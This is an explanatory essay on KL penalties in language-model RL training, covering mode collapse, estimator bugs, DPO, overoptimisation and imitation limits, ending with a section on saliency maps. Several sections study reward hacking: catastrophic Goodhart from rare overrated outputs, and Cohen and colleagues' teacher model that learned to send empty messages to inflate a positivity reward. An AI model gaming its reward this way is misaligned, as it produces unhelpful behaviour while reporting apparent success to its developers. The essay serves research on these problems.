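In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arise determines the strength of the evidence. When someone tosses the coin from the drawer and gets heads, the odds that it is the trick coin go up by a factor of 0.9/0.5. When the evidence is a reward, the developer can change its strength by changing β. Answer C's reward is 4 higher than B's, so at β = 1 the evidence favours C over B by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At β = 0.5 the factor is e⁸, or about 2,980.

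Halving β squares the factor by which the reward reweights each output. A Bayesian would do the same after receiving a second, independent piece of evidence just as strong, but here the developer has only changed a setting and has no new evidence. At β = 0.001, the same reward counts a thousand times as much as it would at β = 1. Korbak et al. set β to 1 or absorb it into the reward, but the developer then has to make the same choice when setting the reward's scale.

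Some reward models have natural units. Developers commonly fit them so that the exponential of the difference between two rewards equals the odds that a person prefers one output to the other, which is some reason to set β = 1. But the odds that an annotator prefers C to B are not the same as the relative probabilities that each is optimal. The case for β = 1 is weaker when a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shifting these rewards to 0 and −1, so that they are never positive, and setting β = 1 implies that a wrong answer has a 37 per cent chance of being optimal. Conditioning on correctness would make that chance zero, which the formula gives only in the limit as β approaches zero.

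Another difference is that the posterior in the coin example expresses doubt about which coin someone drew, while the posterior here specifies how often the model should produce each output. Answer A keeps a probability of 0.24 at β = 1, but this isn't the chance that A is the best answer, since A has the lowest reward. The formula treats the reward as known exactly, which matters when the reward is wrong.

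So the Bayesian reading is exact when the reward is the log-probability of something the developer wants to condition on, as with inoffensive sentences. In other cases it is closer to an analogy. Nor does calling π* a posterior rule out much. For any distribution over the outputs the reference model can produce, the reward

r(x) = β ln [target(x) / π₀(x)]

makes that distribution the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind to make training aim at a particular mixture of two bell curves. Another reward would make the "posterior" a model that answers C 99.99 per cent of the time.

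### Does the target keep the model's diversity?

The strongest challenge to the diversity claim comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one good kind of output and neglects others. Earlier work had often blamed the training process, but GX-Chen and colleagues asked what a perfectly trained model would look like. They compared the probabilities of two outputs, a and b, under the optimum, where Z cancels:

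π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

A small difference in reward can therefore produce an enormous difference in probability. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two outputs, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001 (a commonly used value, according to the paper), the optimal model produces the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as often.

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio. This is usually the case in training on maths problems, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If the reference model produces one correct solution 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal model, whatever the value of β.

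When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more likely under the optimal model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 options, where one group had a reward of 0.75 and another, less likely under the reference, had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the higher-reward group would become more likely once β fell below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. In the three-answer example, the switch from B to C happens at β ≈ 1.19. Near that value each answer has a probability of roughly a third, so the optimal model is more diverse than the reference. When β falls to 0.5, the diversity is almost gone.

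The two papers use "diversity" in slightly different senses. Korbak et al. wanted to preserve the variety of the original model, while GX-Chen et al. want every high-reward output to have a high probability. If two outputs have equal rewards and the original model favors one by 99 to 1, keeping that ratio meets Korbak et al.'s standard but not GX-Chen et al.'s. When rewards are unequal and β is small, the optimum fails both standards, which is the more serious problem for the Bayesian account of diversity. The title of the newer paper is still too strong, because its result covers common settings rather than every use of the penalty.

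#### What happens in training

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with both answers earning the same reward of 1. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most of them that answer was 1, which the original model already favoured.

This experiment supports the theory less well than it first appears to. With equal rewards, the optimal model keeps the original ratio between the two answers. A run that drops one answer has therefore gone past that optimum, and a run that settles on 2 has moved in the opposite direction. Something else in the training process must also be removing diversity.

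Other researchers have proposed causes of mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to the direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(π‖π*) penalises a model more for putting probability where the target has little than for missing part of the target, so training can reinforce the first good solution it finds. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this explains collapse only when a model is too simple to fit the whole target, and language models are very flexible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the same direction can let a model learn something new in one region while leaving its older behaviour alone. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On that account, the KL penalty only works against collapse and needs careful tuning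 to succeed. These explanations can all be partly right, because the solution a perfect optimiser would reach is a separate question from the path a real one takes.

Diversity loss does occur in practice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe models that become more accurate on a single attempt at a problem but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, which suggests they have stopped trying some useful approaches. But the loss isn't inevitable. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another. Both changes are well within the margin of error, and the variety of wording increased.

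#### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues base a remedy on the same formula and call it mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. The program then adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that all the good answers are equally probable at the optimum.

Suppose B and C both count as good in the three-answer example. B becomes the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.5, C's reward becomes 1 + 0.5 × ln(0.29/0.01), or about 2.68. The optimal probabilities of A, B and C then change from 0.003, 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43. In the experiment with random integers, many runs trained this way produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The drawback is that the method ignores differences among the answers above the threshold, even though C's original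 reward was five times B's.

Developers may not want more diversity anyway. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of the KL divergence on mathematical reasoning and got better results from the usual one, probably because, according to the paper, the other direction kept outputs more varied than was useful. *SAGE* compromises by reshaping the reference model to encourage neglected lines of reasoning while keeping the penalty's stabilising effect.

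### A proof that the penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) appeared in November, a month after GX-Chen and colleagues released their paper, and contains a proof that seems to contradict it. The method trains two models against each other. A generator rewrites correct steps of a mathematical solution so that they become wrong, and a checker tries to spot the errors. The checker would learn little if the generator always made the same mistake, so Juneja and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the generator would not collapse in this way.

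The proof starts from the same optimum. If the reference model gives every output a positive probability π₀(x), then the product of π₀(x) and exp(r(x)/β) is also positive, because the exponential is positive whatever the reward. The optimal model therefore gives every output a positive probability, a property called full support, and Juneja and colleagues conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

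The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out near-total collapse. At β = 0.1, the optimum in the three-answer example gives B a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and A about 10⁻²⁰, so a billion samples would almost certainly contain only C. The optimum still has full support because neither probability is exactly zero, but GX-Chen and colleagues were concerned with probabilities too small to matter. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best outputs as β approaches zero.

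Full support is also a very weak property for a language model. The last step of a standard model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so every possible next word gets a positive probability, with or without a KL penalty.

The settings that Juneja and colleagues used show how much the two ideas can differ. They set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.01 and added a bonus, also weighted 0.01, for entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for this combination, which divides the reward by the sum of the two weights, here 0.02. The generator receives a reward of 1 when a wrong step fools the checker and 0 when the checker catches it. If the reference model finds two wrong steps equally likely, but one fools the checker 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the optimal generator would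 produce the first about 485 million (e²⁰) times as often as the second. This calculation holds the checker fixed. In real training the checker also learns, which may reduce the advantage of any one trick, but that protection would come from the checker, not the penalty.

### Four ways to code the penalty

The theorem applies only to a program that optimises J(π), and real programs have to estimate the penalty from sampled outputs. Shah and colleagues studied the two most common estimates, called K1 and K3. With ρ = π₀(x)/π(x) for a sampled output x, they are

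K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose the next word must be "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.37. When the sample is "yes", K1 equals 0.59 and K3 equals 0.14. When it is "no", K1 equals −1.61 and K3 equals 2.39. Both estimators average to 0.37 when weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, so both are unbiased. Programmers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

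Training also needs the gradient of the divergence, and the two estimates behave differently when used to compute it. A program can subtract an estimate from each output's reward, so that the reinforcement learning algorithm favours outputs with higher totals, or it can include the estimate in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it directly.

In the yes-or-no example, the correct gradient with respect to the probability of "yes" is 2.20. It is positive because raising that probability would move the model further from the reference, so the penalty should push the probability down. The middle column below shows the average gradient each version produces in this example. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on maths problems.

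| Version | Average gradient (correct: 2.20) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | 4.44 | Stable, with lower scores |

Only K1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient, meaning one that is right on average. With K1 in the loss, the program differentiates ln π(x), which gives 1/0.9 for "yes" and −1/0.1 for "no". Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.9/0.9 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. The average is always zero because the probabilities add up to one. Shah and colleagues suggest that the remaining noise made some runs unstable. When training stayed stable, the seven-billion-parameter model performed about as well as it did with no penalty.

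With K3 in the reward, the gradient in the example has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the model away from its reference. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss would fix this, because the two errors cancel and leave a gradient of 2.20.

K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO popularised, is the one that follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀‖π). For long outputs it does this word by word. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under the reversed penalty is

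π(x) = β π₀(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is whatever number makes the total equal one. If A, B and C are single words, the optimum at β = 1 is about 0.14, 0.07 and 0.79, compared with 0.24, 0.27 and 0.50 under the intended penalty. Answer A ends up with twice the probability of B despite its lower reward. The Bayesian reading also breaks down here. The factor that multiplies each prior probability is β/(Λ − r(x)), and Λ depends on the rewards and prior probabilities of all the other answers. The "evidence" for an answer would therefore change when an unrelated answer's reward changed.

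The mismatch measurably lowers scores. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss with both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative improvement was about 6 per cent on maths tests and 19 per cent on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16 per cent on maths and 4 per cent on the science questions. But lower values of β gave higher scores with both versions of the penalty, so these experiments support computing the penalty correctly more than they support making it strong.

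They also involved rewards from an automatic answer checker, not from a model of human preferences. An influential early RLHF recipe put the penalty in the reward, where K1 gives the correct gradient, so whether the error occurs depends on which code a developer uses. Large training runs often learn from outputs that a slightly older copy of the model produced, and all four versions are then biased. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised training that was otherwise unstable. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to weight those older outputs that would restore the exact gradient.

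### Direct preference optimization

None of these problems affects the formula for the optimum, which critics of the Bayesian reading use as much as its defenders do. It is also the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative to standard RLHF that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO solves the formula for the reward:

r(x) = β ln [π*(x) / π₀(x)] + β ln Z.

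Computing Z would require a sum over every possible output. But Z is the same for two answers to the same question, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(a) − r(b) = β ln [π*(a) / π₀(a)] − β ln [π*(b) / π₀(b)].

In the three-answer example at β = 1, C's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.50 while B's falls from 0.29 to 0.27. With the unrounded probabilities, the formula gives exactly 4, the difference between the rewards of B and C.

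A developer who has records of which answers people preferred can therefore skip the separate reward model. DPO assumes that the odds of preferring a to b are the exponential of the difference between their rewards, replaces that difference with the expression above, and trains the language model to fit the recorded choices. It doesn't sample outputs during training or estimate the KL penalty, so it avoids the coding errors above.

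DPO needs the formula and the assumption about preferences, but it doesn't need the reward to be evidence in the Bayesian sense or the penalty to preserve diversity. If the penalty fails to preserve diversity, DPO offers no protection, because its target is the same π* and the developer still chooses β. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) even replaces DPO's penalty with one designed to concentrate the model's output further, to try to improve performance.

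## Does a KL penalty protect against errors in the reward?

A KL penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward by keeping a model close to its reference, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. If very large reward errors are common enough, a model can raise its average reward without limit while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks to zero. Staying close to the reference also protects less than it seems to when the reference only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Most RLHF still uses the penalty, but some developers of reasoning models have dropped it, and others keep it mostly to stabilise training.

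### Staying where the reward model is accurate

The outputs that people compare to train a reward model usually come from the reference model or a similar model, so the reward model should be most accurate on outputs that the reference model is likely to produce. If people preferred longer answers because they contained more information, the reward model may learn that length itself is good, and training may then produce very long answers that contain no extra information.

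The penalty discourages unusual outputs like these. Kwa and colleagues call this its main purpose in RLHF, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still introduces the penalty as a way to stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. This reasoning assumes that badly misjudged outputs have little effect when the KL divergence is small, and that the reference model is safe to stay close to.

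### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training moves a language model away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, then trained a language model to score well on a proxy and tracked its gold score during training.

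The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. It is back at its starting level when d is e times as large, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out.

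These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and his co-authors added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalised model had a higher proxy score but not a measurably better gold score. Gao and his co-authors warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

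Stopping early is still useful if the model stops near the peak. But a real project has no gold model to show where the peak is, so choosing β well requires fresh human judgements or some other independent check. The KL divergence alone is a poor guide. When Gao and his co-authors tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the results followed a different curve. They also noted that a small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while the KL divergence stayed low.

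DPO builds the KL penalty into its formula but has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Gao's experiments show that large divergences can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues concluded that whether small ones are safe depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

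Suppose the average reward is near zero, and the chance that an output of the reference model scores above t is t⁻². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. If training raises their share to 1 per cent, the average reward goes up by at least 10. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

The unit is the nat, which is what the formula gives with natural logarithms. Outputs scoring above 1,000,000 are far rarer under the reference, at one in a trillion, but a share of 1 in 100,000 is enough to add 10 to the average. The result is very different if the chance of scoring above t is e⁻ᵗ:

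| Chance of scoring above t | Cost of adding at least 10, t = 1,000 | Cost of adding at least 10, t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻² | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ | about 10 nats | about 10 nats |

With the first distribution, the model can raise its average reward by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, by using rarer outputs with higher scores. Raising the average by 10 with the second distribution takes a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats, and the model reaches that minimum by favouring higher scores gradually.

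A distribution like the first is called heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, a model can have an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen level, so a larger β doesn't help. The formula for the optimum in the previous section also doesn't apply, because the total Z is infinite for every β.

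If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the model can get more reward without producing better outputs. It behaves like its reference model almost all the time but occasionally produces an output that the reward model scores far too highly. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. A real language model also has a limit on the length of its outputs, so its rewards can't be unlimited, though they can behave as if they were over the range that matters. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce another error. For example, if a program trades shares, all losses beyond the cap get the same reward, so the program has no incentive to avoid the larger ones.

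#### When the errors do no harm

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the optimal model's true quality V grows without limit as β falls towards zero if the reward is V plus an error X that is independent of V, both V and X have light tails, and V has no upper limit.

This follows from the formula for the optimum, which multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), or exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Since the error X is independent of the true quality V, the second factor doesn't favour good outputs or bad ones, and the distribution of quality is the same as it would be with no error. Weakening the penalty only improves the result, so the protection comes more from the errors being harmless than from the penalty containing them.

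To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model and 16,000 chat model outputs with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, but one outlier made the larger model's results on random text ambiguous.

They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The heavy-tail theorem requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small increase in divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

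If errors are light-tailed, the overoptimisation Gao found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes random errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest scores go to middling answers that the model happened to overrate, so selecting harder for reward almost never yields an excellent answer.

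### A steeper penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. It penalizes the logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x), which grows slowly as the trained model makes an output more likely than the reference model does. They propose penalizing the ratio itself, which amounts to using the chi-squared divergence. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.01, a trained model that always gives that answer has a KL penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6, but a ratio of 100.

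Unlike the KL divergence, the ratio limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If M is the ratio averaged over the trained model's outputs, the average error on those outputs is at most √M times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs. When M is 100, the limit is ten times that root-mean-square error.

The new penalty also changes the heavy-tailed example. With the t⁻² tail, moving enough probability to outputs above t to get the same increase in reward raises M by about 100 whether t is 1,000 or 1,000,000, so using rarer outputs no longer reduces the penalty. That tail is the borderline case. With the heavier tail t⁻¹·⁵, M rises by about 3 at t = 1,000 and only 0.1 at t = 1,000,000, so using rarer outputs reduces the penalty again.

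Huang, Zhan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the true reward is at most R. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀). At its optimum, no output is more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). If R is 5 and β is 0.5, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

With enough preference data, χPO provably does nearly as well as any model whose outputs the data cover well. This is much closer to a guarantee against reward error than anything the KL penalty offers. The proof still depends on assumptions about how people choose between answers and what the network can represent. The bound also gets exponentially worse as R grows, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

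Another approach is to keep correcting the reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that fresh feedback during training reduces overoptimisation but is often too expensive. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If a and b stayed the same and the distances d from successive rounds added up, four rounds of training, each with a new reward model, would give a gold score about 2.4 times as high as a single run's peak, at the same total distance.

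### An imitator is not the person it imitates

The other assumption behind the penalty is that the reference model is safe to stay close to. That model usually began as a predictor of human text, so at best it imitates people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the person being imitated.

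A KL penalty does not protect against errors in the reward. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. An imitator trained on a limited record of the person's actions gives pressing it a probability of 0.001, because the record can't rule it out. The divergence of the person from the imitator is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, which is almost perfect imitation. Training then raises the probability to 0.1. The trained policy's divergence from the imitator, which the penalty is based on, is 0.37 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person's probability of pressing the button is zero.

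KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distance does. With ordinary distance, if a house is within a mile of a school and the school is within a mile of a shop, the house is within two miles of the shop. Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(trained model‖imitator) small, but even together these don't limit KL(trained model‖person).

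#### Novel situations

Cohen and colleagues proved a more worrying result for an idealised imitator. The imitator treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the person, gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, and updates on what the person does. Any program that predicts the person well can be altered, by adding a few lines, to pursue reward as soon as some particular event happens. If the event has never happened, the original and altered programs have made identical predictions, so the altered one is less probable only because it is longer.

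If the addition took 20 bits, the altered programs would have about a millionth of the weight of the originals. A model could then switch to pursuing reward after the event with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats. A real addition would be longer, since it has to include a procedure for finding high-reward actions, but the total divergence doesn't grow with the time the model spends pursuing reward afterwards. More training data doesn't remove the problem, because it only makes events that have never happened harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this effect grows extremely slowly.

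#### The silent teacher

No real system imitates this perfectly, so the researchers looked for similar behaviour in a language model. They used Mixtral, an open model, to generate conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained a copy to play the teacher and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference.

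They gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) because an ordinary penalty had been hard to tune. Once the teacher found a strategy that earned a high reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce empty messages. The student then tended to produce empty replies too, which the reward program scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget to start this pattern and very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

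GPT-3.5 compared the resulting conversations with the untrained model's, and chose the 20-nat teacher's in 11.3 per cent of comparisons and the 10-nat teacher's in 15.3 per cent. When the researchers allowed longer conversations without raising the KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. A small divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because one early change can affect everything that follows.

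A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to adopt behaviour that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that so many real teachers would keep silent in this way, so the trained model was probably further from people than from Mixtral, though they didn't measure this. The experiment shows that a modest budget can allow a lasting switch to simple, unhelpful behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, which the theoretical argument also assumes.

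#### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed alternative keeps the KL penalty but uses a cautious imitator as the reference. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that it has under any hypothesis about the person that remains plausible. If one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

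As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A model therefore diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. If the person would never press the button, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability, and any finite limit on divergence from the imitator prevents the model from pressing it.

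Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They proved that even with a perfect imitator as the reference, a limit on total variation distance, another common measure of closeness, would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions. They don't recommend replacing KL divergence with other measures in general.

### Tests with unreliable rewards

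The penalty remains in use in RLHF despite these criticisms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most implementations in 2026 still measure KL divergence from a reference model, while many rival techniques have lasted only one generation of models.

There is some evidence that the penalty helps with learned reward models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different penalty, which applies when the difference in total signal size between the final layer's input and output moves away from its original value. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred responses from the model trained with this method on 76 per cent of prompts asking for help, and responses from the model trained without a penalty on 7 per cent. Against a model trained with a KL penalty, the figures were 59 and 11 per cent. This indirect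 comparison suggests that the KL penalty improved on training without a penalty, but by less than the new method did.

The results are weaker when the reward is very unreliable. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write programs and rewarded it for confidence, whether or not the programs worked. They tried four measures of confidence, each once without a KL penalty and once with a penalty of β = 0.005. At the start, the model's answers averaged about 7,300 tokens, and the limit was 8,192.

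| Confidence measure | Final accuracy and length, no penalty | Final accuracy and length, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform guess | 9.3%, 607 tokens | 13.0%, 1,460 tokens |
| Entropy of each prediction | 13.9%, about 8,100 tokens | 12.7%, 1,038 tokens |
| Probability of the whole answer | 13.9%, about 8,000 tokens | 14.2%, 1,170 tokens |
| Lead of the top word over the second | 13.3%, about 8,180 tokens | 14.1%, 1,170 tokens |

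All four penalised runs ended below their best accuracy, with very short answers. Without the penalty, three of the four runs produced answers close to the length limit. The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable because the runs ended at different points. The large improvement in the first row, for example, compares step 80 with step 200. In this setting, a better reward helped more than the penalty did. When Jin and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing tests, it reached 15.4 per cent and stayed stable with no KL penalty.

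### Reasoning models and training stability

Developers of reasoning models often have such a reward, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. This removes much of the original reason for the penalty. DAPO, a widely used training method from 2025, dropped it. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), DAPO and several other works argued for removing it because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to write long chains of reasoning. A penalty on distance would work against the change developers want.

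NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty when it trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 processor-hours. Its researchers thought the argument for removing the penalty applied mainly to models with no earlier training in reasoning, and theirs could already write coherent chains of reasoning. They found that the penalty stabilised training and kept the model from settling too early on a narrow set of outputs. They also mentioned protection against misleading rewards. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that, in a simplified model of planning, the penalty preserves diversity in outputs but sometimes reduces accuracy.

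NVIDIA set β to 0.0001. At that value, a reward of 1 would offset a divergence of 10,000 nats in the objective from the previous section, whereas Cohen's teacher learned to keep silent with a divergence of 20 nats. A penalty this weak may well stabilize training, but it can't keep the model as close to its reference as the safety argument requires.

Even so, NVIDIA's first run became unstable towards the end. The researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimiser, and scores began to improve again. They repeated this whenever progress stalled or scores fell sharply.

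In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty's effect on stability more directly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with DAPO until its score on new problems peaked, then continued from that point with penalties of different strengths (β). Setting β to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. At β = 1, the model remained stable but stopped improving. The checker marked answers correctly throughout, so errors in the reward can't explain the decline. The model was learning habits that worked on the training problems but failed on others.

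Their remedy uses the reference model without a KL penalty. For each problem, they add one correct answer from the reference model to the answers the model learns from, and they train a mixture of the two models. The average score on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent. They also used one of those tests to choose the best version of the model, which biases the result upwards, but scores on the other two also rose.

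For reasoning models, stability has largely replaced protection against reward errors as the reason for keeping a penalty, though the evidence for it is mixed. Textbooks still give the original reason for RLHF with learned reward models. The two purposes can conflict, because resetting the reference helps a long training run continue but stops the penalty from limiting the total distance from the original model. If distances add up as Gao and his co-authors assumed, four stages that each end 5 nats from their own reference would leave the final model 80 nats from the first one.

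## Do saliency maps show what a model relies on?

A saliency map can show how a model's output responds to tiny changes in an image, or roughly where an object is. Users usually want to know which parts of the image the model relied on, and no common method shows this reliably. Some methods produce convincing maps even for networks with random weights. Others have proven mathematical properties, but can give a feature the same score whether raising it would increase the output, reduce it or do nothing. A map can help confirm that a model uses a visible cue somebody already suspects, but it is much less useful for discovering new ones.

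### Methods based on intuition

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified the plain gradient method by comparing a deep network to a linear model such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the size of a pixel's weight is a reasonable measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it for images very close to a given image. The weights of that function are the gradient of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to the pixels. They can be computed in one backward pass through the network. The saliency map shows their absolute values or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

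Simonyan and colleagues expected the largest gradients to lie on the object, and used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent with five guesses per image. The winner had 29.9 per cent but, unlike their method, was trained on the objects' locations. This is a good result for finding objects, but a model need not rely on the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a good explanation would highlight the water.

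Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case where the gradient misses something the output clearly depends on:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave x blank, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

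Plain gradient maps also look speckled. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which gives sharper pictures. A program computes a gradient by sending a signal backwards from the output. At a rectified linear unit, which turns negative values into zero, the signal passes only if the unit was active for the image. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative, to leave out units that count against the class. Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

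Guided backpropagation can get the sign of an input's effect wrong. Suppose a small network computes max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x). For positive x this equals −2x, so raising x lowers the output and the gradient is −2. Guided backpropagation drops the second term's negative contribution and keeps the first term's, so it gives x a score of +1.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network applies small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses the grids from the last convolutional layer:

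1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients within each grid to get one weight per filter.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the result to the size of the image.

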